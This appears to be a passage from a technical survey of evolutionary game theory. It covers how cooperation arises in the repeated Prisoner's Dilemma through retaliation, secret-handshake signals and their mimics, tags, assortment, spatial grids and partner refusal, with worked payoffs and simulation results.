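Always Defect is stable under the first result and unstable under the second. As in Volij's dispute with Binmore and Samuelson, even a tiny loss against residents is decisive under the ordinary definition of stability. Fudenberg and Maskin's players care about their long-run average payoff, which one wasted cooperative move doesn't change. With the usual payoffs, a mutant that signals by cooperating once loses 1 point against a defector but gains 2 points per round with another mutant. If 200 rounds remain, signaling is worthwhile once mutants make up about a quarter of a percent of the population.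 In very long matches, even very small groups of mutants can therefore invade Always Defect.

*Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game* finds a similar but more limited benefit from mistakes. They weaken punishment but also make some conditionally cooperative strategies stable, provided the benefits of cooperation are neither too low nor too high relative to its cost.

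Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem does not contradict Ioannou's experiments, because it requires errors to be very rare and matches to be very long. At error rates of 1 percent, none of Ioannou's runs ended with an automaton that ignores its opponent. At 2 percent, two copies of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift receive a wrong signal about once every 13 rounds, and each recovery lowers their average payoff. The theorem also covers only whether a strategy can resist mutants, not whether a population of 30 will evolve it.

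### Punishment that players carry out

When automata make errors, cooperation can't depend on a threat that is never carried out. With both error rates at 2 percent, two copies of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift are each in the defecting state about 11 percent of the time, and for the three-state automaton the figure is about 18 percent. As errors became more common in Ioannou's runs, a one-state defector took over, and unconditional cooperators won only at error rates around or above one half. Cooperation among these automata therefore rests on retaliation, which regularly lowers the payoffs of faithful partners.

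Win-Stay, Lose-Shift sometimes defects against opponents that have done nothing to deserve it, as it usually does against Always Cooperate. One wrong signal starts a run of defections that lasts about 25 rounds on average, until the next wrong signal ends it. This exploitation keeps unconditional cooperators from spreading and opening the population to defectors. When two copies of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift meet, mutual defection makes both return to cooperation in the same round.

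## Cooperation through signals, without a repeated game

In a single round neither player can retaliate, so defection should take over, as in the earlier calculation with Always Cooperate and Always Defect. Cooperation can still appear if the players exchange signals before they move, even if the signals have no agreed meaning and don't commit anyone to a move. This cooperation usually ends when a defector appears that sends the same signals as the cooperators.

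### The secret handshake

Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, imagined a mutant that sends a costless signal and looks for the same signal from its opponent. The mutant plays as the residents do unless it sees the signal, in which case the two mutants play for a better outcome. According to *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), the argument works if the residents either do not see the signal or gain nothing from seeing it.

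In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, three strategies are enough to follow the argument. Silent defectors send nothing and defect. Handshakers send a signal, cooperate with anyone who returns it and defect against everyone else. Mimics send the signal and then defect. These are their payoffs (row against column):

| | Silent defector | Handshaker | Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Silent defector** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
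| **Handshaker** | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **Mimic** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

If a share h of the population are handshakers and the rest are silent defectors, handshakers average 1 + 2h and defectors average 1. Handshakers therefore spread as soon as two of them can meet. But if a share m are mimics, the mimics outscore the handshakers by 2h + m, which is positive for any mixture, because the game among players who send the signal is again an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

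Robson's main example was a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching the other's action. A mimic that sends the signal and then plays the old action scores badly there, so the better outcome lasts. Robson concluded that players can reach the better outcome only temporarily in the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. For the repeated game, the argument seemed to Robson to make the eventual evolution of cooperation inevitable, presumably because cooperators can retaliate against a mimic.

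### Automata that talk before they play

Miller, Butts and Rode (2002), in *Communication and cooperation*, let automata develop such signals. Before playing a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two automata exchange tokens, each sending one at a time, simultaneously. The main version has two tokens, 1 and 2, with no built-in meaning. A third, the stop token, shows the opponent that the sender has chosen a move, but not which one. When both have chosen, they play the round for the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the exchange reaches a preset limit, an automaton that has not chosen a move gets −5, and an opponent that has chosen gets 2.

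Each automaton has four states. A state either sends a token or settles on a final move, and a table gives the next state for each token the opponent might send. That makes 4 × 4³ = 256 possibilities per state, or about 4.3 billion automata. A handshaker needs only three of its states:

| State | Action | Next state after token 1 or 2 | Next state after the stop token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Send token 1 | 2 | 3 |
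| 2 | Settle on cooperation | – | – |
| 3 | Settle on defection | – | – |

When two copies of the handshaker meet, each receives token 1, moves to state 2 and cooperates. Against a silent defector, which settles at once, the handshaker receives the stop token, moves to state 3 and defects. This defection is not retaliation, because the opponent's move is still hidden and the game ends after both moves. Every match starts from state 1, so an automaton also has no record of earlier opponents.

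The program starts with 50 random automata. In each generation every automaton plays every other once, and its score is its average payoff. To fill each place in the next generation, the program picks two automata at random and copies the one with the higher score. It then mutates half of the copies by picking one state in each and changing either its action or one of its transitions, with equal probability.

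### Short outbreaks in a defecting population

Miller and colleagues hypothesized that no systematic cooperation would appear. Mutual defection dominated most of a 5,000-generation run, but cooperation broke out about 3.5 times per 1,000 generations and lasted 4.5 generations on average.

They counted an outbreak whenever both players cooperated in at least 10 percent of the games. Since mutual cooperation takes two handshakers of the same kind, about a third of the population must be of that kind to reach this threshold. Cooperation was above the threshold 1.6 percent of the time. In a longer run of 50,000 generations, outbreaks came at irregular intervals, with a median gap of about 155 generations and a range from 2 to 1,537.

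Most of the time the automata exchanged few tokens. When an outbreak of cooperation began, their exchanges became much longer and more varied, and they often stayed that way for many generations after cooperation had collapsed. This suggests that the defectors that ended the outbreak kept exchanging tokens.

Random mutation alone might have produced these outbreaks, so Miller and colleagues also ran the model without selection. Cooperation then swung wildly from generation to generation, with no clear outbreaks. The main results held up when two programmers wrote the model separately in different languages, and when the team varied the payoffs, the population size, and the methods of selection and mutation.

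### How an outbreak starts and ends

Miller and colleagues examined the automata present just before, during and just after many outbreaks, and describe a cycle with five stages.

In the first stage, nearly every automaton is a silent defector. It chooses defection in state 1 and never reaches its other three states, so mutations can collect there. In the second stage, a mutation changes the action of state 1 from defecting to sending a token, and the other states come into use. Most of the resulting automata do badly, but a few are handshakers. A lone handshaker earns 1 in every game, like the defectors around it, and can persist by luck.

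Cooperation spreads in the third stage, once a second handshaker is present. With two handshakers among 50 automata, each earns 3 in one game and 1 in the other 48, an average of 1.04 against the defectors' 1. This slight lead leads to rapid growth because selection depends only on which of two scores is higher. Without mutation, the number of handshakers nearly doubles each generation while they are rare.

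Mimics appear in the fourth stage, when a mutation changes a handshaker's action in state 2 from cooperating to defecting. By the rules above, this happens in about 2 percent of copies, so a population of 50 handshakers produces about one mimic per generation. A long exchange of tokens gives no protection, because the mimic inherits the whole handshake from its parent and only the last step has to change. A single mimic then spreads as fast as the handshakers did. Without further mutation, mimics would make up about half of the population after five generations and nearly three quarters after six, by which time mutual cooperation would have fallen below the threshold. This fits the observed average of 4.5 generations reasonably well.

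In the last stage everyone talks and then defects. Talking defectors and silent ones earn the same, so payoffs alone would not bring silence back. Miller and colleagues give two reasons why silence returns. An automaton that talks can get trapped in an endless exchange and lose 5 points. It also uses more of its states, so more of its mutations are harmful, for example by making it cooperate. Both pressures are weak, and silence returns slowly.

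### What extra states and tokens buy

Miller and colleagues also ran the model with 3 to 12 states and 1 to 4 tokens, with 20 runs of 5,000 generations for each combination. Populations of two-state automata soon consisted only of defectors, because an automaton needs separate states for sending a token, cooperating and defecting.

At average values, these were the estimated effects of adding one state or one token:

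| Change | Outbreaks per 1,000 generations | Length of each outbreak | Generations above the threshold, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more state | about +1 | +0.3 generations | +8.4 |
| One more token | +1.7 | +0.15 generations | +12 |

Extra complexity therefore produces more outbreaks but barely lengthens them. Going from 3 states to 12 adds fewer than three generations to an outbreak. According to the fitted equations, cooperation exceeds the threshold only about 11 percent of the time even with 12 states and four tokens, the largest combination.

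Miller and colleagues suspect that a larger automaton is harder to mimic because a mutation is more likely to damage something else. The mutation rule supports this, because the program picks the state to change at random and so picks the one cooperating state a third as often with 12 states as with 4. A population of 50 handshakers then produces a mimic about every three generations instead of every generation. That delays the collapse by about two generations, but once a mimic exists, it spreads as quickly as before.

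Larger automata sometimes had better defences against mimics. In some populations, several handshakes led to cooperation at the same time, so a mimic of one could not exploit users of the others. Some automata also responded to a mimic's tokens in a way that locked it into self-destructive behaviour. This comes close to punishment, but the mimic triggers it by signalling, before defecting. These defences did not make cooperation last.

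### New signals against their imitators

Cooperators can recover from mimicry by adopting a new signal. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied this process with signals that reduce the sender's payoff. Handshakers invade a population of defectors, mimics displace them, and handshakers with a different signal then start the cycle again. As mutation becomes extremely rare, the population cooperates half the time on average. In the version published in 2001, Wiseman and Yilankaya claim only that it cooperates a positive fraction of the time. They also found, to their surprise, that a higher payoff for exploiting a cooperator sometimes increased cooperation.

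Having more signals available strongly favours cooperation. In one model, a population of 100 follows the same replacement rule as in the earlier cycle of Always Defect, Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate, and every player sends one of K free signals. Handshakers cooperate only with partners who send the same signal, and all other players always defect. Mutations are very rare, and each combination of signal and behaviour is equally likely. A single handshaker with a new signal takes over a defecting population about 10 percent of the time. A single mimic, which sends the handshakers' signal but defects, takes over a population of handshakers about 41 percent of the time. But there are K − 1 possible new handshakers for each possible mimic.

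| Signals available | Share of time cooperating |
|---|---|
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 49% |
| 20 | 82% |

Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, derived a general condition for this race. Their players carry a tag, such as a colour, and interact only with others who carry the same one. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b. Let u be the rate of mutations that change only a player's behaviour, which produce mimics, and v the rate of those that change behaviour and tag together, which produce cooperators with a new tag. When selection is weak and mutation rare, cooperators are more common than defectors on average if

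b/c > 1 + 2u/v.

If all combinations of tag and behaviour are equally likely as mutants, this becomes b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1) for K tags. The benefit must then be more than three times the cost with two tags, but only more than 1.2 times the cost with 11. If separate genes control tag and behaviour, however, a new cooperator needs two mutations at once. With a tag of ten binary digits and a mutation rate of 0.1 percent per digit, the benefit has to be about 200 times the cost. Miller and colleagues' automata resemble this second case, because one edit makes a mimic, whereas a new handshake usually requires a chance combination of states.

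Cooperation based on any one tag still collapses. In one of Traulsen and Nowak's simulated populations of 50, cooperation lasted about 1,200 steps, followed by about 3,300 steps of defection and another 1,500 of cooperation on a new tag. *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation* (Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms, 2011) also found that having more signals helps cooperators in finite populations.

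With many signals in use at once, cooperation need not come in separate outbreaks. Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, gave 1,800 players 100 signals, each of which lowered its sender's payoff by a fixed amount of up to half a point. Each player has a probability of sending each signal and a list of the signals it answers with cooperation. Each generation, the program pairs the players at random for one round with the usual payoffs. Cooperation persisted, but the most common outcome was for one player to cooperate and the other to defect, and mutual cooperation was comparatively rare. A signal spread while it led others to cooperate with its senders, and lost its value once defectors began sending it.

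When Abolhasani and colleagues replaced the individual players with population averages, cooperation collapsed. If a share x of responses are cooperative, defecting against any signal earns 1 + x more than cooperating, the same gap as in the calculation with two one-state automata. In the simulation, however, the few players who send a new signal tend to be relatives who also cooperate in response to it, and the averages leave out this link. Cooperation returned when they added a bonus of up to 1.4 points for cooperating with senders of rare signals. This exceeds the gain from defecting only while x is below about 0.4, which helps explain why cooperation stays partial. Abolhasani and colleagues chose the bonus to stand in for the missing link and did not derive it from the behaviour of individual players. The averaged model therefore shows that protection of rare signals would be sufficient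 for cooperation, but it does not measure how strong that protection is in the simulation.

Defectors can mimic cooperators because they can send any signal, but past conduct is harder to fake. In *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018), players see a few of a new partner's past actions towards others, and a few players always follow fixed strategies. If defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, the only equilibrium that survives is for everyone else to defect. This is the case with the usual payoffs, where the gains are 2 and 1. If defecting gains more against a defector, cooperation can last when players see at least two past actions. Cooperation can last in every Prisoner's Dilemma if players see only what their partner did to cooperators, because defecting against a defector then does not damage a player's record.

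### Handshakes in the repeated game

In a repeated game, the opening moves can serve as the handshake, as they do for Tat for Tit, and retaliation can back it up. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, compared all 13,366 pairs of 164 strategies from a public library. For each pair, they simulated populations of 2 to 14 players with matches of 200 rounds, replacing one player at a time until only one strategy was left. They ran each starting mixture 1,000 times.

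Three of the strategies were automata evolved for the purpose, with each candidate scored by how often it took over a population in which it started with half the places. Two of these, with 16 states each, evolved handshakes. TF1 opens by cooperating twice and defecting once, and then cooperates if its opponent has made the same moves. When TF2 meets a copy of itself, it cooperates once, defects twice, and then cooperates from then on. Both defect if a partner defects after the handshake.

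Comparing two strategies written by people helps separate recognition from retaliation. Collective Strategy and Handshake both open with cooperation and then defection, and cooperate with any opponent that does the same. If that opponent later defects, Collective Strategy defects for the rest of the match, while Handshake goes on cooperating. The next table shows how often 13 copies of each strategy held out against a single player using another strategy. If neither strategy had an advantage, the 13 copies would hold out 92.9 percent of the time.

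| Resident | Handshake | Retaliates | Average over all opponents | Against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Strategy | Yes | Yes | 99.8% | 92.1% |
| TF1 | Yes | Yes | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| TF2 | Yes | Yes | 99.5% | 92.5% |
| Handshake | Yes | No | 98.1% | 51.4% |
| Grim Trigger | No | Yes | 95.9% | 92.1% |

Recognition raises the average score, because handshakers cooperate with each other and defect against most intruders. But without retaliation, some intruders can take over about half the time. A mimic that opens with the right two moves and then always defects earns 994 points in 200 rounds against Handshake, while two copies of Handshake earn 598 each. Against Collective Strategy, which retaliates, the same mimic earns only 206.

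Handshakes made the automata worse at invading. In populations of 14, TF2 ranked 30th as an invader and TF1 46th, because many residents retaliate against the defection in the handshake. The best invader was a 16-state automaton from Knight and colleagues' library, evolved to score well in tournaments. A single copy took over in 21 percent of runs, compared with 7 percent for a neutral mutant. Like most of the strongest invaders, it has no apparent handshake.

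These populations had no mutation, so handshakers never produced mimics, whereas in Miller and colleagues' model they constantly did. The comparison also left out errors. Knight and colleagues expect handshakes to fail easily when moves can go wrong, since one mistake in the opening makes two copies treat each other as strangers. The third automaton they evolved, TF3, was the only one trained with errors, in 1 percent of moves, and it developed no handshake. It also had half as many states as the other two, so we can't tell from this one case whether errors were the reason.

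## Neighbours and the choice of partner

Handshakes help cooperators by letting them cooperate only with their own kind. Cooperators gain a similar advantage without a signal if they meet one another more often than they would by chance. Such assortment can arise when players interact with and copy their neighbours, or when they leave partners who defect.

### How much assortment unconditional cooperation needs

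Suppose that each player meets its own kind with probability r, and otherwise draws an opponent at random from the whole population. If a share x of the population plays Always Cooperate and the rest play Always Defect, the average payoffs in a single round are:

- Always Cooperate: 3r + 3(1 − r)x
- Always Defect: 1 + 4(1 − r)x

When r = 0, the payoffs are the same as under random matching, and defection always earns more. Cooperation earns more than defection when x is below (3r − 1)/(1 − r).

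A rare cooperator among defectors earns 3r and the defectors earn 1, so cooperation spreads if r is above one third. A rare defector among cooperators earns 5 − 4r against their 3, so the cooperators keep it out only if r is above one half. Between these values the population settles into a mixture, which is one third cooperators at r = 0.4. Cooperators need a higher r to keep defectors out than to invade because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

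These are demanding thresholds. Biologists call the same quantity relatedness, and for full siblings it is one half.

### Repetition with a little assortment

Cooperation needs much less assortment when matches are repeated. Van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012), in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, varied both the chance of another round and the degree of assortment, and let every finite automaton appear as a mutant. Without assortment, their populations swung between cooperation and defection and spent more time defecting. A little assortment produced high levels of cooperation, based on strategies that respond to the opponent.

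With the usual payoffs, a rare Tit for Tat player among defectors earns 3 per round when it meets its own kind, which happens with probability r. Against a defector, it earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each later one, an average of δ, where δ is the probability of another round. Its overall average is 3r + (1 − r)δ, which exceeds the defectors' 1 if r is above (1 − δ)/(3 − δ).

| Assortment needed | One round | Four rounds on average | 200 rounds on average |
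|---|---|---|---|
| For a rare Tit for Tat player to spread among defectors | 33% | 11% | 0.25% |
| For Always Cooperate to keep out a rare defector | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Longer matches lower the values in the first row but not the second, because Always Cooperate never reacts to its opponent. The parameter space therefore has three regions. Below the values in the first row, Always Defect resists a rare retaliator. Above one half, cooperators need no retaliation. In the wide region between them, retaliators can invade defectors and defectors can invade unconditional cooperators, so lasting cooperation has to rely on retaliation.

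Assortment shifts the balance between invasions into and out of cooperation even when it is too low to reach the middle region. In the next table, matches last four rounds on average and exploiting a cooperator gives a payoff of 5.

| Assortment r | Tit for Tat spreads among defectors when its share is above | Defectors invade a mixture of Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate when the share of Always Cooperate is above |
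|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 50% |

A few extra meetings between Tit for Tat players nearly remove the barrier to cooperation. Preventing a return to defection takes much more assortment. Assortment makes a rare defector sometimes meet other defectors, but Always Cooperate still scores the same as Tit for Tat and can drift in as before. Indirect invasions therefore continue, though defection ends sooner and cooperation lasts somewhat longer.

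Assortment does not help cooperation in every kind of structure. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022), players meet only members of their own group but sometimes imitate outsiders. Compared with a well-mixed population of the same size, groups raised cooperation when its benefit was small and lowered it when the benefit was large. One likely reason is that players in a small group compete with their own partners, so harming a partner improves their own standing.

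### Automata on a grid

Kirchkamp (1995), in *Spatial Evolution of Automata in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, places 6,400 players on an 80 × 80 grid whose opposite edges join, so the grid has no border. Each player interacts with its eight nearest neighbours. The starting population is a random mixture of the 26 distinct strategies with at most two states. A player uses one automaton against all its neighbours but keeps a separate state for each, so it can punish one neighbour while cooperating with the others.

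In the main version, each pair of neighbours plays with probability one half each period. After 20 to 28 periods, a player compares the automata in its neighbourhood, including its own, and adopts the one with the highest average payoff per game. The model has no mutation, so an automaton that dies out cannot return. A player who changes automaton starts in the new one's initial state, but the neighbours keep their states. Two neighbours who both play Grim Trigger can therefore defect against each other forever if one adopted it after the other had been provoked.

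A straight boundary between cooperators and defectors shows why reacting to the opponent matters on a grid. A player on the boundary has five neighbours of its own kind and three of the other. With the usual payoffs and only one-state automata, the cooperator averages 15/8 ≈ 1.9 and the defector averages 20/8 = 2.5. If the cooperators play Tit for Tat instead, they average 18/8 = 2.25 after the first round, and the defectors average 1.

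Kirchkamp's simulations agree with this calculation. Populations of one-state automata cooperated only when they gained little by exploiting others and lost little by being exploited. Two-state automata cooperated over a much wider range of payoffs. When all pairs played in every period, nearly everyone cooperated if the payoff for mutual cooperation was more than two thirds of the way from the payoff for mutual defection to the payoff for exploiting a cooperator. With the usual payoffs, mutual cooperation would have to earn more than about 3.67 instead of 3. Random timing widened the range further.

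Grim Trigger survived under most payoffs and, where cooperation was incomplete, usually earned more than the population average. When all pairs played in every period, a strategy that Kirchkamp calls Blinker also survived. It alternates between cooperation and defection whatever the opponent does. Once its defection has provoked Grim Trigger, Blinker averages 0.5 per round with the usual payoffs, and Grim Trigger averages 3.

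Blinker's survival depended on timing. Players in this version judged an automaton only by its latest payoffs, so they tended to copy Blinker just after it had defected. Parent and copy then cooperated in the next period and stayed in step. Whole clusters defected together, attracted imitators in those periods, and lost few members in between. Random timing broke up the clusters and almost eliminated Blinker, while Grim Trigger remained. When players judged automata by their whole record as well as their latest payoffs, exploitation became rarer and payoffs more equal.

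Under random matching, strategies that persist side by side must earn the same on average, since otherwise the better one would displace the other. On the grid they can earn different amounts indefinitely, because players see only their neighbours' results. To test how much this matters, Kirchkamp used a smaller grid of 21 × 21 and let players learn from ever larger areas, up to the entire population. Cooperation declined gradually as the learning area grew, and it survived for a substantially smaller range of payoffs when learning was global. Enlarging the area in which players interact had a similar effect.

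These results show that local retaliators can spread from a random start, but they are little evidence of whether cooperation lasts. A player who already has one of the best-scoring automata keeps it, so neutral automata rarely replace one another. This rule and the absence of mutation suppress most of the drift that indirect invasions depend on.

Memory and neighbours also reinforce each other in later work. Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues (2013) combined strategies that remember one round with a spatial population in *Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity*. Cooperation dominated even when the temptation to defect was strong. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) covers strategies of any memory length among neighbours. It derives conditions for cooperation to emerge and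 introduces a measure that separates the effect of the strategies from that of the network.

### Choosing and refusing partners

Players on a grid cannot get away from a bad neighbour. In 1994, E. Ann Stanley, Dan Ashlock and Leigh Tesfatsion introduced a model in which automata choose their partners, and Ashlock and colleagues explored how its settings affect the results.

A generation has 30 players and 150 iterations. Each player tracks the payoff it expects from a game with every other player, starting at 3. In each iteration it offers a game to the player from whom it expects the most, choosing at random among ties. It refuses offers from players from whom it expects less than a tolerance threshold of 1.6 and accepts all others. A refused player gets 1 point. A player who expects less than the threshold from everyone sits out and gets a "wallflower" payoff of 1.6. Fitness is the average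 of all payoffs received.

After each game or refusal, the player updates its number for that partner:

new expectation = 0.7 × old expectation + 0.3 × payoff received

The weight on the old expectation, 0.7 here, is the memory weight. Repeated bad results lower the expectation as follows:

| Games with the same partner | Partner exploits the player every time | Both defect every time |
|---|---|---|
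| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.98 |
| 3 | Refused | 1.69 |
| 4 | Refused | 1.48 |

A player therefore tolerates one exploitation but not two in a row, and two defectors stop playing each other after four games.

This rule protects even Always Cooperate. Suppose a single Always Defect joins 29 players who always cooperate. It can exploit each of them twice, earning 5 points each time, for 58 such payoffs in all. After that they refuse to play it, and it gets 1 point per refusal. Its average payoff over the generation is at most about 2.55, while the cooperators' stays close to 3. In a round-robin tournament the same defector would earn 5 in every round.

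At these settings, about three quarters of the 100 runs that Smucker and colleagues examined reached full cooperation. All expectations then stayed at 3, so players chose partners at random, and each pair played only about ten games. Cooperation still broke down occasionally. Some mutants cooperated for several games and defected in the last few, too late for their victims to refuse them often. These mutants spread until naive cooperators became scarce, then died out. Smucker and colleagues expect every fully cooperative population to be invaded eventually, because its unused states decay.

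Most of the other populations in Ashlock and colleagues' runs settled into defecting once against each partner and cooperating afterwards, for an average of about 2.69. A mutant that always cooperates can do very well there. It loses the first game with each partner, but the partner's 5 points raise the payoff it expects from the mutant to 3.6, so everyone keeps choosing the mutant and it earns 3 in each later game. Once such cooperators become common, the others score 5 points against each of them and overtake them, and the cooperators usually disappear.

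When players refuse partners too quickly, populations can end up as wallflowers, who defect against everyone, find everyone intolerable and spend the rest of the generation alone. This happened when the tolerance threshold was high or the memory weight was low. With a memory weight of 0.4, being exploited once lowers a player's expectation to 1.2, and the player refuses all further games. Populations of wallflowers also arose when the payoff for being refused or sitting out was high.

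Wallflower populations persist because a lone cooperator loses to every defector it meets and has nobody to cooperate with, but two cooperators could find each other and play together for the rest of the generation. Ashlock and colleagues calculated that a random population of 30 automata with 16 states contains on average about 1.5 that always cooperate with their own copy, compared with 7.5 if the automata have one state. No wallflower populations appeared with one-state automata, and they disappeared in two settings with a low memory weight when Ashlock and colleagues doubled the population to 60 and lengthened the generation.

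In another experiment the tolerance threshold could mutate. It rose to about 2.1 on average, and above that level a player refuses anyone who has exploited it once in their first game. Average payoffs were about 2.8, lower than with the fixed threshold, partly because more populations became wallflowers. Selection thus favoured less tolerance than would have been best for the population.

### Whether refusal is punishment

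An Always Cooperate player can refuse to play a defector without ever defecting itself, so refusal is not retaliation. If memory-based punishment means only retaliation by the automaton, these populations can cooperate without it.

However, refusal depends on memory, because each player keeps 29 expectations, each summarising its whole history with one partner. Refusal also imposes a loss, since the defector gets 1 point instead of a possible 5, the same as if its victim had defected in return. The memory and the sanction are now in the rule for choosing partners instead of the automaton. In most of the experiments the designers fixed that rule, so selection did not produce it. The sanction is also less precise than Tit for Tat's, because a player responds to its own low payoffs, so a defector will refuse another defector just as a cooperator would.

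Refusing to play with a partner can harm a player less than retaliating, because the player can cooperate with someone else in the same iteration. Defecting against a faithful partner after misreading a signal can start a feud.

Leaving a partner after a defection needs only one round of memory, and it creates assortment. Suppose half of a large population always cooperates and the other half always defects. Cooperating pairs stay together for ten rounds on average, all other pairs separate after one round, and single players find new partners at random. In the long run, cooperators have a cooperating partner in 76 percent of rounds and defectors in 24 percent, so r is 0.52. Cooperators earn 2.28 per round and defectors 1.96. If cooperating pairs last only five rounds on average, r falls to 0.38 and defectors earn more than cooperators, 2.24 against 2.07.

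But a rare defector in a large population of this kind always finds another cooperator to exploit and earns 5 in every round. Leaving is therefore not enough to keep it out, unlike in a population of 30, where it soon runs out of victims. *Repeated games with partner choice* (2025) similarly finds that when defectors are rare, residents who stay and retaliate lower the defectors' payoffs more than residents who leave do. When defectors are common, leaving works well because the players looking for partners are mostly defectors.

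Cooperators can make leaving more effective by opening each new partnership with defection. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) studies players who follow a fixed sequence of moves and start again with a new partner when the sequence breaks down. One strategy defects until the last step of its sequence and then cooperates for good. Pure defection dies out as the sequences get longer. If cooperators open with two defections, a defector who moves from partner to partner earns 2.33 per round, the same as against the three-state automaton described earlier. Starting over with a new partner takes the place of the automaton's return to its punishment states.

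Partner choice may also be easier to evolve than retaliation. André (2023), in *Adaptive parsimony as an evolutionary solution to the equilibrium selection problem*, requires each new ability to have an advantage when it first appears. The ability to reciprocate has no advantage among pure defectors, so reciprocity cannot start. Choosing between partners can be useful even if nobody reciprocates. In André's example, an investor tries each partner once and continues only if it gains from the investment. Some investments benefit the investor whatever the partner does, so this habit spreads even among partners who never give anything back. Partners then gain by rewarding investors, because rewarded investors stay.

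André's requirement rules out drift, which the indirect invasions in simulated populations depend on. The two approaches therefore differ on whether neutral changes can build up a complex strategy. Assortment would weaken André's objection, because in four-round matches a rare Tit for Tat player has a direct advantage among defectors once r exceeds 11 percent. But mutation would still have to produce the whole strategy, which by André's count is four changes away from Always Defect, while Always Cooperate is only one change away.
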